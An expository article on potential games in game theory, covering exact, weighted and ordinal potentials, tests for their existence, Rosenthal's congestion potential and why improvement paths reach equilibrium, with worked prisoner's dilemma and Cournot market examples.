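# Potential games: how improving deviations lead to equilibrium

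## What a potential game is

In game theory, a potential game is a game in which a single function of all players' choices, called the potential, increases whenever one player makes a move that benefits that player. The players need not want the same things. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) include the prisoner's dilemma and competition between a few large firms as examples, and in both the players' interests conflict. Yet each player's incentive to move alone is the same as if all players received one common payoff. Each move that benefits the player making it raises the potential, and when the potential is at its maximum, no player can gain by moving alone, so the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

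Robert Rosenthal gave the first argument of this kind in 1973. He studied congestion games, in which the cost of using a resource such as a road depends only on how many players use it, and found a function that falls whenever one player lowers their own cost by switching. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley built the general theory in *Potential Games*, which they first drafted in 1988 and published in 1996, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from them. The potential falls in congestion games, where players minimise costs, and rises in all other games, where they maximise payoffs.

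### Deviations and equilibria

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. The players choose once, at the same time. A strategy profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one strategy for each player, and $u_i(x)$ is the payoff player $i$ receives under that profile. Writing the profile as $x = (x_i, x_{-i})$ separates player $i$'s strategy from everyone else's. In a unilateral deviation, player $i$ switches from $x_i$ to $y_i$ while the others keep their strategies, which gives the profile $(y_i, x_{-i})$.

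The prisoner's dilemma is the usual first example. As Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, tells the story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and the police can convict them of a major crime only if at least one informs on the other. With Monderer and Shapley's payoffs, where a higher number is better and the row player's comes first, the game looks like this:

| | Column confesses | Column stays quiet |
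|---|---|---|
| **Row confesses** | 1, 1 | 9, 0 |
| **Row stays quiet** | 0, 9 | 6, 6 |

If both players are staying quiet and the row player switches to confessing, her payoff rises from 6 to 9. Confessing is therefore a better response, which is a deviation that raises the mover's payoff. It is also her best response, the one that raises her payoff the most, because her only options are to confess or stay quiet.

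A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone:

$$u_i(x) \ge u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } y_i.$$

The only equilibrium here is the profile in which both suspects confess, because a suspect who switched to silence would drop from 1 to 0. Both would prefer the 6 they would get if both stayed silent, but they would have to switch together, and the definition considers only one player switching at a time. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε. If the row player confesses and the column player stays silent, the column player could gain 1 by confessing and the row player could gain nothing by switching, so that profile is a 1-equilibrium. The profile in which both stay silent is a 3-equilibrium.

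Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, represents a game as a graph. Each profile is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another whenever some player gains by that deviation. The equilibria are the dots that no arrow leaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two arrows leave the profile in which both suspects stay quiet, one for each suspect's deviation to confessing. Each arrow leads to a profile in which only one suspect confesses, and from there another arrow leads to mutual confession.

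With two strategies apiece, a better response is always a best response. A market with three firms shows the difference. Each firm $i$ chooses a quantity $q_i \ge 0$ of the same good, the price falls by 1 for every unit that anybody sells, and the price at zero sales exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$u_i(q) = q_i\,(12 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Economists call this Cournot competition. If the other two firms sell 6 units between them, firm 1 earns $q_1(6 - q_1)$, which is 5 at one unit, 8 at two and 9 at three. If firm 1 is selling one unit, switching to two is a better response, and switching to three is the best response. When each of the three firms sells 3 units, each earns 9 and is at its best response to the others, so $(3,3,3)$ is an equilibrium.

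### Four kinds of potential

An exact potential is a function $\Phi$ on strategy profiles whose change under any unilateral deviation equals the mover's change in payoff:

$$\Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x) = u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \quad \text{for all } i,\ x,\ y_i.$$

Monderer and Shapley's potential for the prisoner's dilemma has these values:

| | Column confesses | Column stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
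| **Row confesses** | 4 | 3 |
| **Row stays quiet** | 3 | 0 |

If both players are staying quiet and the row player switches to confessing, her payoff rises from 6 to 9 and the potential rises from 0 to 3. If the column player then confesses too, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the potential rises from 3 to 4. By symmetry, the payoff and the potential also change by equal amounts in the other two deviations. Only differences in $\Phi$ matter, so adding 100 to all four entries would give another exact potential.

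Yildiz gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to think with: $u_i(x) = \Phi(x) + d_i(x_{-i})$. Every player receives the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. In the table, the row player's payoff minus the potential is −3 whenever the column player confesses and 6 whenever he stays quiet, whatever she does. The players' interests conflict only through these extra terms, which can be large, but no player can influence her own.

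Whether a game has an exact potential depends on the sizes of its payoffs, which is unusual. Osborne points out that payoffs in a strategic game normally serve only to rank outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would do. If we triple the column player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, every ranking stays the same, but the game no longer has an exact potential. As the players move from mutual silence to mutual confession, their successive gains are now 3 and 3 if the row player moves first, but 9 and 1 if the column player does. An exact potential would have to rise by both 6 and 10 between the same two profiles, which is impossible.

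A weighted potential absorbs such changes of unit. It needs one positive number $w_i$ per player such that

$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) = w_i\,\big[\Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x)\big].$$

In the tripled game the old table still works, with weight 1 for the row player and 3 for the column player. (Some authors put the weight on the other side of the equation, which is worth checking before borrowing a bound from them.)

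An ordinal potential matches the payoff change only in sign:

$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) > 0 \iff \Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x) > 0.$$

Yildiz gives a small example of a game with an ordinal potential but no exact or weighted potential. If both players cooperate, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both defect, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Each player always gains by defecting, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential. An exact potential would require the gains from mutual cooperation to mutual defection to have the same sum whoever moves first, but they sum to 3 if the row player does and 2 if the column player does. Weighting the gains can't make the sums equal, because the row player gains 1 in either order, while the column player gains 1 by moving first and 2 by moving second.

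In a generalised ordinal potential the implication runs one way only:

$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) > 0 \implies \Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) - \Phi(x) > 0.$$

Every deviation that benefits the mover raises $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ may rise or fall when the mover is indifferent. In Milchtaich's graph, such a function numbers the dots so that every arrow leads to a higher number. Milchtaich simply calls it a potential.

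The extra freedom matters in a game with payoffs (1, 0) and (2, 0) in the top row and (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the bottom row. From the top left, the row player gains by moving down, the column player then gains by moving right, and the row player gains by moving up. The column player is then indifferent about moving left, which returns play to the start. An ordinal potential would have to rise three times, stay level once and end at its starting value, which is impossible. A generalised ordinal potential can fall on the last step, so the game has one, with values 0 at the top left, 1 at the bottom left, 2 at the bottom right and 3 at the top right.

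Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is generalised ordinal.

### Why a maximum of the potential is an equilibrium

If $\Phi$ is an ordinal potential, replacing every player's payoff with $\Phi$ gives a game in which all players receive the same amount and the equilibria are exactly those of the original game.

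A profile $x$ fails to be an equilibrium of the original game exactly when some player $i$ has a strategy $y_i$ with $u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) > u_i(x)$. By the definition of an ordinal potential, this inequality holds if and only if $\Phi(y_i, x_{-i}) > \Phi(x)$. So $x$ is an equilibrium if and only if no single player can raise $\Phi$ by changing strategy. At a maximum of $\Phi$, no change by any player or group can raise it, so every maximum is an equilibrium. Exact and weighted potentials are ordinal, so the result covers them too.

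For a generalised ordinal potential, only half of this holds. If no player can raise $\Phi$ by deviating alone, then no player can gain by doing so, since any gain would raise $\Phi$. The converse can fail. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, shows this with a game in which two players receive 0 whatever they do. Every profile is an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential, but most functions have profiles from which a player could raise them.

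An exact potential gives the size of a deviating player's change in payoff as well as its sign, so a profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when no single player can raise $\Phi$ by more than ε. With a weighted potential, the threshold for player $i$ is $\varepsilon/w_i$. An ordinal potential gives no such threshold, because a small rise in $\Phi$ may accompany a large gain in payoff.

An equilibrium need not maximize the potential. Yildiz describes two people who each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each receives θ. A player who invests alone receives θ − 1, and a player who stays out receives 0. The exact potential is θ when both invest, 1 − θ when neither does, and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0.75, both investing and both staying out are equilibria, with potentials of 0.75 and 0.25. Neither player can raise the potential alone when both stay out, because a switch by one player lowers it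 from 0.25 to 0.

A potential does not always have a maximum, but in a finite game it must, so every finite game with any of the four potentials has an equilibrium. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* notes that such games are also attractive for learning, because many processes in which each player follows her own simple rule converge to these equilibria.

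An infinite game can have a potential but no equilibrium. Voorneveld repeats an example in which two players name whole numbers $i$ and $j$ and receive $i - j$ and $j - i$. The sum $i + j$ is an exact potential, but there is no equilibrium because both players always want a higher number. A game with an exact potential does have an equilibrium if its strategy sets are closed and bounded and its payoffs are continuous. The difference in $\Phi$ between two profiles is the sum of each player's own payoff change as the players switch strategies one at a time, so $\Phi$ is also continuous and reaches a maximum, which is an equilibrium. The same assumptions do not guarantee a maximum for an ordinal potential. Voorneveld constructs a two-player game on the unit square, with continuous payoffs, in which no ordinal potential has a maximum.

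### Gradient, smoothness and concavity

When strategies are quantities rather than items on a menu, calculus becomes available. The three-firm market has the exact potential

$$\Phi(q) = 12(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) - (q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_3^2) - (q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3).$$

We can check this by collecting the terms that contain $q_1$. They add up to firm 1's profit, and the other terms do not change when firm 1 changes $q_1$. The same is true for the other two firms.

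The gradient $\nabla\Phi(x)$ is the list of slopes of $\Phi$, one for each variable with the others held fixed. On a map of a hillside, it is an arrow at each point that points straight uphill and is longer where the ground is steeper. Player $i$'s part, $\nabla_i\Phi(x)$, contains the slopes with respect to that player's own strategy. For an exact potential, these equal the slopes of the player's payoff with respect to the same strategy. In the market, firm $i$'s part is 12 minus twice its own quantity minus the total quantity the others sell. This is 8 when every firm sells one unit and 0 at $(3,3,3)$.

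The gradient also gives the tangent at $x$, the flat surface that touches the hill there. Its height at another point $y$ is $\Phi(x) + \langle \nabla\Phi(x), y - x\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add the products.

Smoothness is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A function is smooth with constant $L$ if

$$\|\nabla\Phi(y) - \nabla\Phi(x)\| \le L\,\|y - x\|,$$

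where the double bars measure ordinary length. For a function of one variable with a second derivative, this says that the second derivative stays between $-L$ and $L$. Imagine a flat board that touches the hill at $x$. On a smooth hill the ground curves away from the board gradually, and at distance $d$ the gap is at most $Ld^2/2$. Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, state the bound for functions to be minimised. For a potential that players push upwards, the useful half is

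$$\Phi(y) \ge \Phi(x) + \langle \nabla\Phi(x), y - x\rangle - \tfrac{L}{2}\|y - x\|^2.$$

The joint smoothness constant $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes when all strategies can change together. The own-strategy constant $L_i$ bounds only how fast player $i$'s part of the gradient changes as $i$'s own strategy changes. $L$ can be much larger than $L_i$. *Random Permutations Fix a Worst Case for Cyclic Coordinate Descent* (2016) has an example with $n$ variables, essentially half the square of their sum, in which every $L_i$ is 1 and $L$ is $n$. In the three-firm market, each $L_i$ is 2 and $L$ is 4.

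Concavity concerns the shape of the whole hill. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, describes a concave function as one for which a straight line between two points of the graph never passes above the graph. Think of a dome: a rod between two points of its surface runs inside it, and a board laid against it anywhere stays on or above it. In symbols, for a function with a gradient,

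$$\Phi(y) \le \Phi(x) + \langle \nabla\Phi(x), y - x\rangle.$$

Strong concavity with constant $\mu > 0$ means that, at every point $y$, the function lies below its tangent plane at $x$ by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|y - x\|^2$, so it has no flat stretches. A smooth, strongly concave function therefore lies between two downward parabolas that touch it at $x$, a wide one above and a narrow one below.

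In the market one can compute the drop. If the quantities change by $d_1, d_2, d_3$, the potential ends up below its tangent by exactly

$$\tfrac12\big[d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)^2\big].$$

The squared sum is between zero and three times the sum of the squares, which gives $\mu = 1$ and $L = 4$. Because the potential is concave, it never rises above its tangent plane at any point. At $(3,3,3)$ the gradient is zero, so the tangent plane is level and the potential's value there, 54, is its maximum.

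### The order of work

To prove that improving moves lead to an equilibrium, we first need to establish whether the game has a potential, and of which kind. Then we need to show that the moves stop. This is easy in a finite game, but in an infinite one they may never stop. Next, the gradient of the potential bounds what one player can gain by a single move. If the potential is smooth and concave, such bounds can be used to prove that play approaches the maximum, and the same constants limit the number of moves. The order in which players move can change that number, and the argument can fail if they move simultaneously. Finite games with many players and potentials without concavity need separate treatment. The last question is what the equilibrium is worth to the players, because the potential does not measure their welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 4 where both suspects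 receive 1, and 0 where both receive 6.

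## Testing for a potential and computing it

One can check a candidate for an exact potential by comparing its change with the mover's change in payoff for each deviation. More often, there is no candidate to check. Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper gives a test that uses only the payoffs, summing the movers' payoff changes along sequences of deviations. If a game passes, sums of the same kind give the potential.

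### Cycles of four moves

Pick two players, $i$ and $j$, and keep everyone else's strategy fixed. Player $i$ switches from $x_i$ to $y_i$, and player $j$ switches from $x_j$ to $y_j$. Then $i$ switches back, and so does $j$, which returns play to where it began. If we leave the other players' strategies out of the notation, the movers' payoff changes add up to

$$\begin{aligned}
&[u_i(y_i,x_j)-u_i(x_i,x_j)] + [u_j(y_i,y_j)-u_j(y_i,x_j)] \\
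+\;&[u_i(x_i,y_j)-u_i(y_i,y_j)] + [u_j(x_i,x_j)-u_j(x_i,y_j)].
\end{aligned}$$

A game has an exact potential if and only if this sum is zero for every pair of players, every pair of strategies for each of them, and every combination of the other players' strategies (Theorem 2.8 of the paper).

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma start out silent, the row player gains 3 by confessing, and the column player then gains 1 by confessing too. The row player then loses 1 by going back to silence, and the column player loses 3 by doing the same. These four changes sum to 0, and because each player has only two strategies, there is no other cycle to check.

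Matching pennies fails the test. Two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 to the column player if they differ. Suppose both show heads and the row player moves first. Every move in the cycle then turns a win for the mover into a loss, which lowers the mover's payoff by 2, so the sum is −8. If the column player moves first, every move turns a loss into a win, and the sum is 8. Because every move in this second cycle raises the mover's payoff, the game has no generalised ordinal potential either.

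Half of the theorem is immediate. If the game has an exact potential $\Phi$, each bracket in the sum is a change in $\Phi$, and the changes around a closed loop cancel. For the other half, it helps to rearrange the condition:

$$\begin{aligned}
&[u_i(y_i,y_j)-u_i(x_i,y_j)]-[u_i(y_i,x_j)-u_i(x_i,x_j)] \\
=\;&[u_j(y_i,y_j)-u_j(y_i,x_j)]-[u_j(x_i,y_j)-u_j(x_i,x_j)].
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is how much $j$'s switch changes $i$'s gain from switching, and the right side is how much $i$'s switch changes $j$'s gain. Both are 1 − 3 = −2 in the prisoner's dilemma, while in matching pennies they are 4 and −4.

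Now fix any profile $z$, set $\Phi(z)=0$, and walk from $z$ to $x$ by letting player 1 switch from $z_1$ to $x_1$, then player 2 from $z_2$ to $x_2$, and so on. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the total of the movers' payoff changes:

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[u_k(x_1,\dots,x_k,z_{k+1},\dots,z_n)-u_k(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},z_k,\dots,z_n)\big].$$

*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) shows that every exact potential has this form, whether or not the payoffs are continuous. The remaining step is to show that the four-move condition makes this function a potential.

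Suppose player $i$ changes $x_i$ to $y_i$. The terms for players before $i$ stay the same. Player $i$'s own term changes by what $i$ gains from the deviation while the later players are still at $z$. The term for each later player $k$ also changes, because $k$ now switches from $z_k$ to $x_k$ against $y_i$ instead of $x_i$. By the rearranged condition, that change equals the amount by which $k$'s switch alters $i$'s gain. Adding these changes to $i$'s gain with the later players at $z$ gives $i$'s gain with everyone else at $x$. So $\Phi$ changes by exactly $u_i(y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)$, which completes the proof.

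In the prisoner's dilemma, a walk from mutual silence reproduces the earlier table.

The only free choices in computing $\Phi$ are the starting profile and its value, and they change $\Phi$ only by a constant. If $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are both exact potentials, any unilateral deviation changes both by the same amount, so $\Phi-\Psi$ stays unchanged. At most $n$ such deviations lead from any profile to any other, so $\Phi-\Psi$ is constant across all profiles.

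### Faster tests for finite games

A two-player game with 100 strategies apiece has 24,502,500 of these cycles, but most of them are redundant. If each player's strategies are numbered in any order, the profiles form a grid. The sum around a large rectangle is the total of the sums around the unit squares inside it, because the walks around neighbouring squares cross their shared edge in opposite directions and its contributions cancel. Checking the 99 × 99 = 9,801 unit squares is therefore enough. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) derives the same count from Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, credits the version for any number of players to an unpublished manuscript by Hino.

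Sandholm's own test uses whole payoff matrices instead of cycles. For two players, it subtracts from each entry of a player's matrix the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the overall average of the matrix. This removes everything that depends on one player's choice alone and leaves the part that depends on both choices jointly. The game has an exact potential if and only if this procedure gives the same result for both players' matrices.

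In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs average 5 in the top row and 3 in the bottom row, 0.5 in the left column and 7.5 in the right column, and 4 overall. The top left entry becomes 1 − 5 − 0.5 + 4 = −0.5. All the entries become −0.5 where the suspects do the same thing and 0.5 where they differ, and the column player's matrix gives the same numbers. In matching pennies, all the averages are zero, so the matrices do not change, and one is the negative of the other.

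The averages also give the potential. Each entry is the sum of the shared matrix's entry, the row player's average for that row minus their overall average, and the column player's average for that column minus their overall average. For the prisoner's dilemma this gives 1.5 at mutual confession, 0.5 where one suspect confesses and −2.5 at mutual silence. These are the earlier values minus 2.5, which makes the four entries sum to zero.

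With more than two players, one repeats the comparison for every pair of players and every combination of the others' strategies. For $p$ players with $n$ strategies each, this takes time proportional to $p^2n^p$. The game has $pn^p$ payoffs, so with few players the test takes little longer than reading them. Checking every four-move cycle would take time proportional to $p^2n^{p+2}$. One can also build a candidate potential along a tree of deviations and then check it, which takes time proportional to only $pn^p$ but requires storing all $n^p$ values. Sandholm recommends Hino's unit squares in practice because they require exactly as many equations as the matrix test, with less storage and preparation.

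Neither method uses the fewest possible equations once there are three players. Three players with two strategies each have eight profiles, which form the corners of a cube, and the unit squares are its six faces. If the sums around five faces are zero, so is the sixth. In general the minimum is

$$(p-1)n^p-pn^{p-1}+1.$$

*On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) claims to give the first minimal list of equations for testing whether a finite game has a potential. But six years earlier, Sandholm had described a procedure that needs only the same number of checks, because building the candidate potential makes the remaining equations true automatically.

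For three players with ten strategies each, testing for an exact potential requires checking at least 1,701 equations in the game's 3,000 payoffs. Payoffs drawn at random will almost never satisfy them all, though a game that nearly satisfies them may still behave much like a potential game. Exact potentials usually come from structure in the payoffs, such as a common price or a shared road.

### Games with derivatives

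When strategies are numbers in an interval, the moves in a four-move cycle can be arbitrarily small. Let player $i$ raise her strategy by a small amount $d_i$ and player $j$ raise his by $d_j$. The amount by which $j$'s move alters $i$'s gain is then approximately $d_id_j$ times a cross-derivative, the rate at which the slope of $i$'s payoff in her own strategy changes as $j$'s strategy rises. The four-move condition turns into

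$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j \text{ and all } x.$$

By Monderer and Shapley's Theorem 4.5, a game whose strategy sets are intervals and whose payoffs have continuous second derivatives has an exact potential if and only if ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for every pair of players i and j. This condition checks only tiny cycles, which is enough for the same reason that checking unit squares is enough on a grid. For a weighted potential, the two derivatives need to be equal only after each player's payoff is divided by that player's weight.

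The sum along a path becomes an integral. Along the straight line from a fixed profile $z$ to $x$, it is

$$\Phi(x)=\int_0^1\sum_i\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}\big(z+t(x-z)\big)\,(x_i-z_i)\,dt,$$

and any other smooth path between the two profiles gives the same value.

In the three-firm market, write $Q$ for the total quantity. The slope of firm $i$'s profit in its own quantity is $12-q_i-Q$. This falls by 1 when any other firm sells one more unit, so all the cross-derivatives equal −1 and the game passes. Starting from zero output, the slope at the point $tq$ is $12-t(q_i+Q)$, which gives

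$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi(q)&=\sum_i q_i\int_0^1\big[12-t(q_i+Q)\big]dt \\
&=12Q-\tfrac12\sum_i q_i^2-\tfrac12Q^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Since $Q^2$ is the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of the pairwise products, this is the potential given earlier for the market.

For a general linear demand curve with intercept $a$ and slope $b$, the cross-derivative is $-b$, but the 1996 paper prints it as $a$. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the cross-derivative is the same for both firms either way, but a smoothness constant computed from the printed value will be wrong.

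The firms can have different cost functions, because a cost that depends only on a firm's own output drops out of the cross-derivative. But if demand is not linear and the price is $P(Q)$, the cross-derivative is $P'(Q)+q_iP''(Q)$ for firm $i$ and $P'(Q)+q_jP''(Q)$ for firm $j$. These differ wherever $P''(Q)\neq 0$ and the two firms sell different amounts.

A strategy may also be a vector, for example when each firm decides how much to sell in each of several cities. Arefizadeh and colleagues prove that the same test works if the set of profiles is convex, provided that the test covers every pairing of one of $i$'s variables with one of $j$'s. A player with three variables and a player with two thus give six equations at every profile. If firm 1's sales in one city lower the price that firm 2 gets in another, while firm 2's sales there have no effect on firm 1, the game has no exact potential,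 even if each city would pass the test on its own. Pairs of variables belonging to the same player need no check, since both derivatives come from a single payoff function and so always agree.

### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game each strategy is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route. If $k$ players use resource $e$, each of them pays $c_e(k)$ for it, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources in the chosen set. Write $n_e(x)$ for the number of players who use $e$ at profile $x$. Rosenthal's potential is

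$$\Phi(x)=\sum_e\big[c_e(1)+c_e(2)+\dots+c_e(n_e(x))\big].$$

The potential is the players' total cost if they arrive one at a time and each incurs the cost at the moment of arrival. When a player leaves a resource, its bracket loses the last term, $c_e(n_e(x))$, which was the player's cost there. When a player joins a resource, its bracket gains $c_e(n_e(x)+1)$, which is the player's new cost there. The brackets for resources the player keeps do not change. The potential therefore changes by exactly the mover's change in cost, whether or not costs rise with the number of users.

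Suppose three drivers can each take a narrow road, where the trip takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, or a wide road, where it always takes 25 minutes. If all three take the narrow road, each spends 30 minutes and the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. A driver who switches to the wide road saves 5 minutes, and the potential falls by the same amount, to 10 + 20 + 25 = 55. The drivers' total travel time falls by more, from 90 minutes to 65, because the two still on the narrow road also save time. The new profile is an equilibrium, since either of those two would go from 20 minutes to 25 by switching, and the third would go from 25 back to 30.

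Conversely, Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that one can match up the strategies so that all the payoffs agree. The construction uses the decomposition $u_i(x)=\Phi(x)+d_i(x_{-i})$. It is easier to follow if we describe each resource by the payoff it gives its users, which is the negative of its cost.

We represent the shared term with one resource for each profile $a$, which each player $i$ uses whenever $i$ plays $a_i$. The resource gives each user a payoff of $\Phi(a)$ if all players use it, and zero otherwise. At profile $x$, the only resource that all players use is the one for $x$, so each player receives $\Phi(x)$ from these resources.

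For the other term, we create one resource for each player $i$ and each combination $b$ of the other players' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and any other player $j$ uses it except when playing $b_j$. A lone user receives $d_i(b)$ from it, and two or more users receive nothing. Player $i$ is alone on it exactly when the others play $b$, so the resources created for $i$ give $i$ a total of $d_i(x_{-i})$ and give the other players nothing.

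The prisoner's dilemma becomes a congestion game with eight resources. Some of these resources give a payoff only when both players use them, which is the reverse of congestion, so the theorem does not imply that a potential game will resemble traffic. The number of resources grows as fast as the number of strategy profiles, so the construction rarely simplifies a calculation.

Rosenthal's potential depends on all users of a resource paying the same. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, drops that assumption and finds that even a generalised ordinal potential may not exist. In his example two players each choose one of three resources. Player 1 likes resource 1 best if she has it to herself, then 2, then 3, and likes resource 1 least if she has to share it. Player 2 likes resource 2 best if he has it to himself, then 1, then 3, and likes resource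 2 least if he has to share it. The mover gains at every step of this cycle, where the first number in each pair is player 1's choice:

$$(3,2)\to(2,2)\to(2,3)\to(1,3)\to(1,1)\to(3,1)\to(3,2).$$

The game has two equilibria, (1, 2) and (2, 1), so a game can fail a test for a potential and still have an equilibrium.

### Why ordinal potentials are harder to detect

No four-move cycle in Milchtaich's game consists entirely of gains, so checking only four-move cycles would miss the game's longer cycle of gains. Checking four-move cycles is enough for an exact potential, because if the payoff changes around a long cycle do not sum to zero, neither do those around some four-move cycle inside it. But an ordinal potential depends only on the signs of the changes, and a long cycle of gains can enclose four-move cycles that each contain a loss.

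In a finite game, a computer with the full payoff table can search for cycles of deviations, of any length, in which every mover gains. A generalised ordinal potential exists exactly when there are none. For an ordinal potential, the search must also cover cycles in which some movers gain and the rest break even. Ewerhart (2017) reports in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* that Voorneveld and Norde proved in 1997 that an ordinal potential exists exactly when there are no cycles of either kind and the ordering of profiles meets a further condition, which matters only in infinite games.

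The difference between exact and ordinal potentials is sharper when each player knows only their own payoffs. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) proves that two players with $N$ strategies each must exchange a number of bits that grows as a power of $N$ to find out whether their game has an ordinal potential. With $n$ players who have two strategies each, the number is exponential in $n$. Both bounds hold even if the players may randomise and make occasional errors.

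In the two-player proof, a large game is built from $N^2$ small ones. Each small game contains a cycle of gains only if two particular payoffs, one known to each player, are both high. Extra payoffs prevent cycles that run between the small games. To find out whether the large game has a cycle, the players must therefore find out whether both payoffs are high in any of the small games, a problem known to require a lot of communication. An exact potential is much easier to test for in this setting. Each player can compute one of Sandholm's two matrices alone, and the players can then check whether the matrices are equal, with a small chance of error, by comparing short random summaries of them.

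Monderer and Shapley wrote in 1996 that they knew of no useful test for an ordinal potential in differentiable games. In some games, though, one is easy to find. If three firms in a Cournot market have the same unit cost $c$, each earns $q_i(P(Q)-c)$, and the product $q_1q_2q_3(P(Q)-c)$ is an ordinal potential wherever all quantities are positive. For each firm, this product is its own profit times a positive number it cannot influence. This works even when demand is curved and the exact test fails. But finding such a product takes luck or experience, and failing to find one doesn't show that the game has no ordinal potential.

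Ewerhart obtained conditions that can prove there is none. Take an equilibrium at which players $i$ and $j$ are both in the interior of their strategy sets, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be their two cross-derivatives there. Draw a small square around the equilibrium, with corners at distance $\varepsilon$ above or below it in each player's strategy. Let $i$ move up while $j$ is high, then $j$ move down, then $i$ move down, then $j$ move up. Each player's payoff is level in their own strategy at the equilibrium, and its curvature affects both ends of a side equally, so for small $\varepsilon$ only the cross-derivatives matter. The movers' gains are approximately

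$$2\varepsilon^2m_i,\qquad -2\varepsilon^2m_j,\qquad 2\varepsilon^2m_i,\qquad -2\varepsilon^2m_j.$$

If $m_i$ is positive and $m_j$ negative, all four are gains and the game has no potential of any kind. If the signs are swapped, the same holds for the reverse walk. An exact potential requires $m_i=m_j$ at every profile, while an ordinal potential requires that they not have opposite signs at an interior equilibrium.

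The sign condition rules out a potential in a contest for a prize that two players value differently. Suppose each player spends some effort and wins with a probability equal to their share of the total. If the prize is worth 2 to one player and 1 to the other, they spend 4/9 and 2/9 in equilibrium. The stronger player's best response rises by half of any small increase in the weaker player's effort, while the weaker player's best response falls by a quarter of any small increase in the stronger player's. The signs are opposite, so there is no potential, and the same holds for any two different valuations. If both players value the prize at $V$, the game has the ordinal potential $x_1x_2\big(V/(x_1+x_2)-1\big)$ for positive efforts. But its cross-derivatives have opposite signs at every profile where the efforts differ, so applying the sign condition away from equilibrium would wrongly rule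 out a potential.

With three or more players there is a second condition, and it is an equation. If none of the cross-derivatives at an interior equilibrium is zero, there must be positive weights $w_i$ such that

$$w_i\frac{\partial^2u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=w_j\frac{\partial^2u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

for every pair of players at that equilibrium. This is the test for a weighted potential, applied at a single point. It is surprising that an assumption about signs alone should produce an equation, but the reason is again a cycle: when the equation fails for three players, one can find a small box around the equilibrium with a cycle of gains along its edges.

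Both conditions concern only the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. A game can satisfy them and still have a cycle of gains elsewhere, so in general they can refute a claim that an ordinal potential exists but cannot establish one. Ewerhart did find classes of games in which they are enough. One is price competition between firms with differentiated products, where $\theta_{ij}$ measures how much a rise in firm $j$'s price adds to firm $i$'s sales. With three firms the second condition becomes

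$$\theta_{12}\,\theta_{23}\,\theta_{31}=\theta_{21}\,\theta_{32}\,\theta_{13}.$$

If all six effects equal 1, the equation holds. If one of them is 2 instead, the equation fails and no potential exists. *Ordinal potentials in smooth games* (Ewerhart, 2020), the published version of the work, shows that the price game has an ordinal potential when these effects are nonzero and satisfy both conditions, and gives a formula for it.

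## Why improving moves must stop

An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time moves and strictly gains. If every such path ends after finitely many moves, the game has the finite improvement property. A path can end only where no player can gain by moving alone, so in a game with this property the players reach an equilibrium regardless of the order in which they move or which better responses they choose.

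Every finite game with an ordinal potential $\Phi$ has the finite improvement property, which means that every improvement path ends. Each move on an improvement path raises the mover's payoff, so it also raises $\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ keeps rising, the path never returns to a profile it has already visited. The game has only finitely many profiles, so the path must end.

The proof uses only one direction of the definition, that every gain raises $\Phi$, so a generalised ordinal potential is enough. It also shows that a path has fewer moves than the game has profiles. If the three firms in the Cournot market must choose whole quantities from 0 to 12, there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles, so a path has at most 2,196 moves. The potential gives a better bound. Profits are now whole numbers, so every gain is at least 1. Since $\Phi$ is 0 at zero output and never exceeds 54, a path that starts there has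 at most 54 moves. In games with many players, improvement paths can be exponentially long.

### From finite paths to a potential

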